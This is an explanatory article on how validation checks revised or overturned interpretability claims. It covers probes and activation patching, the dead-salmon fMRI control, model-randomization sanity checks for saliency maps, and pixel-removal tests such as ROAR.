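# Interpretability claims revised or overturned by validation checks

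## What interpretability claims say and how a check can refute them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs are good enough. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the trained network ends up following, and the weights have no labels, so researchers have to infer those rules by looking inside the network. An interpretability claim is a conclusion they reach this way, for example that certain pixels decided how a classifier labelled a photograph, or that a certain layer of a language model stores facts.

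Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace modern interpretability research to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the filters of an image classifier responded to. Work on language followed, much of it between 2016 and 2019, and researchers later tried to reverse-engineer whole computations inside language models. Some of the resulting claims failed when researchers ran a control, a comparison in which the claimed structure is absent and a sound method should therefore give a different result.

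### Six terms and a network that adds

In an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Between input and output sit three internal units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output layer multiplies the second unit by one and the other two by zero. Two runs look like this:

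| Input (i, j, k) | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 7, 1, 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The numbers in the three unit columns are *activations*, the values a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has far more of them. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In every layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to that list, and blocks called MLPs add the result of processing each token on its own.

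An *attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. One common method measures how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. In the adding network every input scores 1, because raising any of the three numbers by one raises the sum by one. The same calculation over the pixels of a photograph produces a saliency map. As Barez and colleagues note, such scores show which inputs matter but not how the network processes them. The adding network's scores would be the same if it added i and j first and then k.

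A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the adding network, a probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. In the run on 2, 3, 4, overwriting the second unit with the 12 from the other run changes the output from 9 to 12. Overwriting the first unit with 8 instead leaves the output at 9. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Setting the second unit to zero gives an output of 0, while setting the first to zero doesn't change the output. Researchers also use an average or a value from another input in place of zero, and this choice can change the conclusion.

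A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In the adding network, it consists of the three inputs, the second unit and the output. A well-known example from language models is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let the model learn a pattern from its prompt. Researchers usually define the task with a set of prompts and judge the circuit by how much of the full model's performance on those prompts it recovers.

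### Present, used, or doing a named job

The first unit of the adding network holds i + j perfectly but has no influence on the output. A researcher with only the probe result could easily conclude that the network adds i and j and then uses the subtotal. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early probing researchers largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds.

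The weakest claim in common use is that information is *present* in the activations. It requires a probe that predicts the property on inputs it was not trained on, and a control task to show how much of that success the probe could have achieved by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

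To show that the model *uses* the information, an experimenter has to change the activations, by patching or ablation, and measure whether the output changes too. A positive result shows only that changing these activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. There may be other routes to refusal, and the effect may not hold on new kinds of prompt. After a negative result, the component may still contribute to the behaviour in normal operation, because large networks often contain redundant pathways that can compensate when one is ablated. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect. The adding network has no such backup, so ablation is conclusive there.

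The claim that a component does a *named job* is the most ambitious. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticize many studies for locating a component with a causal effect without specifying how it operates. Researchers can also mislabel a component they have located correctly. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine article *el*, and a researcher who finds a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the evidence equally well, though only the first label implies that the translator is biased. More examples of the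 same sort can't distinguish the two labels, so the researcher needs sentences that only one of them fits, such as one about a man with another profession.

To test a claim that a component does a particular job, a researcher has to predict the effects of interventions from the job description in advance, and use inputs for which rival descriptions lead to different predictions. For the second unit of the adding network, the exact prediction is that if the researcher patches in 12, the output must be 12. If the claim is also that only this component does the job, the researcher has to rule out other components that could do the same.

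Authors often write as if they had the stronger kind of evidence. In a pilot audit of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. The typical two-step gap was a probing result reported with the verb "encodes". The figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately with each other. The scheme also took words at face value, so "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even where it may only have meant "the circuit we found". A more lenient coding gives 47%. The audit concerns wording and does not show that half of the findings are wrong, but readers do need to work out which claim the evidence supports before asking whether a check refutes it.

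### What gives a check its force

A check is any test that could show a claim to be wrong, and its value depends on how likely a false claim is to pass it. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosophy of statistics. If the proposed mechanism is absent, the method should be very likely to reveal its absence, so P(pass | claim false) should be small. Suppose true claims pass a test 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence.

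Many interpretability results were never tested in this way. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos complained that researchers seldom stated what result would count against their hypothesis. They also warned that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a phenomenon, whether or not the picture is accurate.

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The software divides the scan into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and runs a separate statistical test on each. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations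 and asking it what emotion the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001 per voxel, with a minimum cluster of three voxels, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

At a threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel with no real activity will still test positive about once in a thousand tests. Across 8,064 voxels, that makes about eight false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or more than 99.9%. But neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active regions. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the chance of any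 false positive across the whole search, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither left any significant voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

The salmon had to be dead for the experiment to work. Active voxels in a living salmon could have been noise or a response to the photographs. A dead salmon can't respond to photographs, so a positive result can only count against the procedure.

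The salmon result counts only against that procedure and did not show that any particular finding about human brains was false. Bennett told Live Science, for *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to get the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that correction also pushes real effects below the threshold, and that falling below the threshold does not mean an effect is zero. A claim that fails a strict check may have had too little data behind it.

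One way to check an interpretability finding is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with the same architecture and random weights, as the model-randomization test does for saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports this kind of check on BERT, an early transformer language model. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of the trained model. However, no layer had a statistically distinguishable advantage over the same layer in 100 randomly re-initialised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Such a test can need little computation, since 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value just under 0.05.

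Sentiment can still be decoded from the trained model's activations, but this no longer supports the claim that the model learned something in training that makes decoding possible, because decoding works about as well on untrained copies. Some errors can't be detected by either random-network comparisons or statistical corrections, especially when several incompatible explanations fit the same trained model equally well.

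### When an error counts as caught

An error counts as caught if a check contradicted a claim that someone had made or a field had widely assumed. The people who made the claim must then have withdrawn or narrowed it, or critics must have disputed it on stated grounds. A general warning about a method does not count until someone ties it to a claim and runs the test. A better method does not count either, because it can replace an older one without proving it wrong.

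The salmon study meets this standard. It refuted many researchers' assumption that a strict threshold per voxel, together with a minimum cluster size, kept false positives under control. In the journal paper that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies published in 2008 had used a proper correction. The share ranged from 60% to about 75% across five journals, and was 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. An earlier survey, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, so leaving it out was common for some years.

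A claim that fails a check is *overturned* when no useful version of it survives, as with "the first unit drives the output" in the adding network. It is *narrowed* when a weaker version, or one that covers fewer cases, still stands. The assumption about thresholds was narrowed, since Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for choosing a region to test on a second, independent set of data.

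A claim is *contested* when its defenders have a specific reply to the check and no experiment has settled the matter. They often reply that the check was flawed. Patching and ablation can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training (off-distribution states), and the output may then change more because the activations are unusual than because of what the component does.

This way of counting favours checks that researchers often run. A check that they recommend but seldom apply will have caught few errors even if it is good at catching them, so having caught few is weak evidence against it.

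## Saliency maps and the model-randomization test

Researchers often use the model-randomization test, which repeats an analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers and concluded that some popular saliency methods produced nearly the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Other researchers have since explained mathematically why this happens, found a bug in the original code, and debated how much the test can measure.

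### How the methods compute a map

An image classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. If S is the score of a class and x is the image, the plain gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient map shows how fast the model's output S changes when each pixel value changes slightly. For a linear classifier, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, and most of the other methods are designed to produce cleaner maps.

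Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Most units in these classifiers are ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged and output zero otherwise. Let f be a unit's activation for this image, and R the gradient that reaches it from the layer above. Three methods differ only in what they send on to the layer below:

| Method | Value sent back through a ReLU |
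|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if f > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

A very small network shows what the extra condition does. It has two positive inputs, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit computes x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂, and the output is three times the first minus twice the second. The gradient is (1, −2). Guided Backpropagation discards the −2 on the way back and gives (3, 0), which puts all the importance on x₁ even though x₂ has the larger effect. Now change the output weights from 3 and −2 to 5 and −1. The gradient becomes (4, −1), a clearly different map. Guided Backpropagation gives (5, 0), which is the same picture as before once the software rescales it for display. (Flipping the sign of an output weight would alter it, so the map is not wholly independent of the weights even here.)

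Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, with a feature map Aᵏ recording where filter k responds. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, then computes a coarse heat map, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heat map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x̄, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the difference:

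E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline. Any pixel that is the same in both gets a score of zero. Gradient × Input is a simpler related method that multiplies the plain gradient by the image. Both formulas therefore contain the image as a factor.

### What happened when the weights were random

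Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked toward the input, adding one layer or block at a time until no learned weights remained. In the other version, they randomized a single layer and kept the learned weights in the rest. They tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

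Four measures compare the maps from before and after randomization. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which measure how well the pixels keep their order of importance, one using signed scores and the other using their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Gradient maps compared with pure noise scored almost exactly zero on all four, so a high score means that two maps are alike.

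Gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps showed no change on any architecture or dataset. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, their maps still clearly showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

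In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the two small datasets instead of randomizing the weights. They trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Their Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so a viewer could easily mistake one for a sensible explanation.

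Edge detectors show why visual inspection is not enough to validate a saliency map. An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found that the Guided Backpropagation maps resembled it most. The edges in a photograph of a bird trace the bird, where a person expects the evidence for "bird" to be, so an edge map looks right even though it has nothing to do with the classifier.

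Part of a saliency map's structure comes from the network's architecture. For a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum, Adebayo and colleagues showed that the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding positions activate the filter. In a uniform patch of sky, that pattern of activation is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the map, even if the filter is random. They also compared Guided Backpropagation maps from a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and from a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. The random copy is a control, like the dead salmon in brain imaging, because it contains no information about bone age for a map to reveal.

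### Why the weights drop out

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image in a simple random network. The network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by ReLUs and a random output layer. At each small patch of the image, the saliency map is a sum of the filters that the patch activates, weighted by the output layer. For the plain gradient, these weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights. A filter is active only if it overlaps positively with the patch, so active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch, and adding them with positive weights reproduces it. Together, the patches reproduce the image, whichever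 class the map is meant to explain.

The approximation works with a realistic number of filters, since on the order of a thousand filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 keep the error below 0.1. DeconvNet gives noise in this simple network but behaves like Guided Backpropagation once the network has max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest response in each small area. The theorem assumes random weights and does not carry over directly to trained ones, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained network, VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the network's Guided Backpropagation maps were almost identical for the top class and for randomly chosen classes, while its gradient maps differed greatly.

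Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in a related family of methods, the best known of which is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass a relevance score back through the network instead of the gradient. Under one common variant, the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole map is a product of these matrices applied to the output layer's relevance scores.

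Suppose every layer has two units, and a unit in the layer above sends its relevance down in the proportions (0.7, 0.3) if it is the first and (0.4, 0.6) if it is the second. After one layer, it matters a good deal which unit the relevance came from. After four layers the proportions are (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), so it hardly matters at all. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix can be written C = cγᵀ, and for any vector v,

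Cv = (γᵀv)c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the output layer can change the map's strength or sign but not which pixels stand out, even though that layer determines the class.

Sixt and colleagues then checked this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same for a given photograph. Of the methods they classed as modified backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance mix, and when they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. This is good evidence for the theory, which predicted the effect of a change that nobody had any other reason to make. One form of LRP, which is equivalent to Gradient × Input in ReLU networks, is not affected.

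The matrix theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because the method's extra condition at every ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a single explanation for both groups of methods without requiring the matrices to be non-negative.

Sixt and colleagues also reported a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used for Guided Backpropagation. The bug kept the maps identical even when the randomization had reached the early layers, so the original finding that the maps never changed was too strong. With corrected code, the map still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. A map that does not depend on the last layer cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

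Sixt and colleagues suggest some reasons why so few people had noticed the defect. There is no correct map to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network when an explanation looks odd. The standard test images mostly contain one object, and a map that marks the object looks right for any class. They also suggest that the defect may be harmless in some applications, such as using LRP on brain scans to find signs of Alzheimer's disease, where local detail is enough to predict the diagnosis and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

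### Disputes about the test

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo and three colleagues that preceded the main study, reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), co-inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised an early objection in a note on that paper. They traced the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis, which dropped the signs of the scores and included black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always score zero against a black baseline. Once signs are dropped, two lists that share many zeros correlate strongly even if their other values are unrelated. If both lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers elsewhere,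 their rank correlation is already above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' saliency maps fell to zero. When they dropped the signs and excluded black pixels, the correlation was about 0.4. This is expected because the formula multiplies by the image, and multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42. The remaining correlation therefore comes from the image, not from anything the network learned.

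This reply succeeds for the numerical comparison, and the full version of the study reports the correlation both with and without signs. The reply is weaker for the maps as people use them, because people look at the picture, often with the signs removed, and can then still see a bird in the map of a random network. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that careful display needs more work and did not claim to have shown the method is trustworthy. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input keeps maps similar across different weights, and that conclusions reached on images do not carry over directly to text.

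Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task confounded the test. If an image contains only a digit, a good map of a trained network should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may mark it too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then agree even if the method is sound. The task influences both the trained model and the images it sees, so a comparison on one kind of task cannot isolate the effect of the model.

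Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map is known and a random network should not produce it. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from a fixed group of classes. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object, and the maps for random networks looked different. They concluded that the model-randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

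Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on the model, but not the narrower claim that the maps don't depend on the last layer. The networks they compared also differed in the early layers, and a map can depend on those without depending on the last one. The confound also doesn't help someone who wants to explain a classifier of ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network give the same map for a photograph, the map gives no information about training, whether the cause is the method or the task.

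The most detailed criticism is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022). Five of its six authors had helped introduce LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in the outcome. They began by showing that two tests rank Guided Backpropagation differently. When they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, the class score fell faster for regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. On the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation ranked below those three methods.

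Part of the explanation is that noise improves a method's result. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the score. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, and some of their advantage may come from that.

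Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing a network from the top down leaves much of it intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank whether or not the later layers are randomized. Strong activations in the early layers also tend to stay influential. If a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger, the chance that random weights make the weak ones contribute more is about 3% at most by their formula. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, also limit the effect of randomization. Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that hardly changed was still accurate.

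These arguments undermine the use of the test to rank methods, though Binder and colleagues accept that it can still show whether randomization affects a map at all. Their blurring experiment doesn't settle which ranking is right either, because an edge detector might do well on it by marking the places with the most fine detail for blurring to remove. Both Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random on ROAR, a stricter removal test that retrains the network.

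### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their "smooth" version randomizes from the first layer upwards, so that no learned features survive underneath the random ones. It also averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to remove the advantage that noise gives. The gradient methods did worse under this version, as expected from Binder's argument, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to account for only about a tenth of the gap.

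Their "efficient" version drops similarity altogether. It measures the complexity of a map by the entropy ξ of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and calculates the relative rise once the whole network is random:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The reasoning is that a random network should give a less orderly map. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in 2018. This reversal deserves some caution because the formula measures only whether a map becomes more disordered, so a map could move to entirely different pixels and score zero. In some settings, a random map, included as a lower bound, ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1.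 The new versions generally did better than the original, but the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 and the differences were not always statistically significant.

The saliency maps from every method tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when all the weights were randomized. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding, because the randomization included the early layers.

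### Which verdicts survive

The claim that a Guided Backpropagation map shows why a network chose a particular class is overturned for ordinary photographs. The map stays the same when the last layer is randomized and barely changes when the user asks about a different class, and none of the critics has explained away either result. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from the same map, so that detail has the same problem. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the map can show where an image contains structure that the network's earlier layers respond to. On some purpose-built tasks, this structure is the object that determines the label. The 2018 finding that the map does not depend on the model has also been narrowed, to say that the map depends very little on the model's later layers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still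 states the stronger version.

Sixt and colleagues showed that LRP with the z⁺ rule also fails the model-randomization test. The evidence is stronger than for Guided Backpropagation because it includes a theorem as well as experiments. Results for Integrated Gradients remain mixed, since its signed scores depend on the model's weights but its unsigned maps can be misleading.

The gradient and Grad-CAM still pass, but passing is weaker evidence than it first seemed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made Gradient × Input and LRP pass by adding one small step that compares the scores of all classes at each pixel and sets some pixels to zero as irrelevant. That may be a real improvement, but the test can't establish that it is. The recommendation to prefer gradient methods because their maps changed more under randomization is contested, and the case for it is weak,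 since noise alone can produce a large change.

Researchers still use the test in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes a new image classifier from the deepest layers to the shallowest and compares the maps by rank correlation without signs, among other measures. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights. A method that drew fresh random noise for every network would also produce low similarity.

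## Removing pixels to test attributions, with and without retraining

The blurring experiment of Binder and colleagues is a removal test. Researchers delete the parts of an image that an attribution method scored highest and measure how much the network's output falls. If the output depended on those parts, it should fall quickly. Researchers often use the resulting scores to rank attribution methods, but different versions of the test rank the same methods in different orders. A large part of the fall can also come from the damage to the image rather than from the loss of important pixels.

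### Deleting pixels in order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and put the squares in order of their saliency scores. Starting with the highest, they filled one square after another with random colours and recorded the network's score for its original prediction after each step. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all images:

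AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here f is the class score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and L is the number of steps. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.9 for the class, and removing the image a quarter at a time lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The falls from the starting value are 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, which average to an AOPC of 0.62. If another method's removal order gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its AOPC is 0.38, so it ranks as the worse method on this test.

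Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP came first on all three, ahead of DeconvNet and the plain gradient. All five authors had helped develop LRP. On one collection, the gradient's order did worse than a random one.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores that have since become standard. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are set to a constant value, starting with the most important, so lower is better. In the example above, the two methods would score about 0.24 and 0.54. The *insertion* score is the area under the same kind of curve as sharp pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so higher is better. The paper also introduced an attribution method, RISE, which runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks,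 giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared several methods on 100 images per dataset. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score but a much worse deletion score than LRP and DeepLIFT (0.044 against 0.014). A likely reason, given in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely.

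### How much of the fall comes from unfamiliar images

Researchers who delete pixels must choose what to replace them with. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the test reveals an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. They used blur for insertion partly to avoid such false shapes, but not for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

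The false balloon is one case of a general problem. An image with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike the whole photographs a classifier was trained on. The class score may fall because the image is off-distribution, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy, which shows that most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there.

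The ranking of methods also depends on what replaces the removed pixels and the order of removal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a small network trained to classify the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They removed either the most important pixels first, where a good method makes the score fall quickly, or the least important first, where a good method makes it fall slowly. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, Gradient × Input ranked first on one test and last on the other. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best when they removed the least important pixels first.

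An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Painting an edge in the average colour leaves a line in the same place, so the network can still detect where the edge was. Random colours destroy more of the edge, and Tomsett and colleagues found that using them changed the ranking.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured how consistently each test ranked the methods across images. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The study shows that removal tests can be unreliable, but it covers only one network and one dataset.

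### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of the images. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, up to a chosen percentage, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
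4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained from the start on images with grey pixels, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy still falls a long way, the method has probably found informative pixels.

They applied ROAR to 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and also ran a reverse version that removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. A random ranking and a Sobel edge detector served as controls. Because neither uses the network, a sound attribution method should beat both.

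The accuracies below are percentages after removal of the top 90% of pixels, so lower is better:

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
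| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels. The only exception in the full results is Guided Backpropagation with 10% of pixels removed, which beat random by 0.4 to 1.6 points. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient did no better. On Food-101, networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 83.14% accuracy, almost as high as with every pixel.

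SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods. Like SmoothGrad, both start from attribution maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helped so much, but they noticed that the two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

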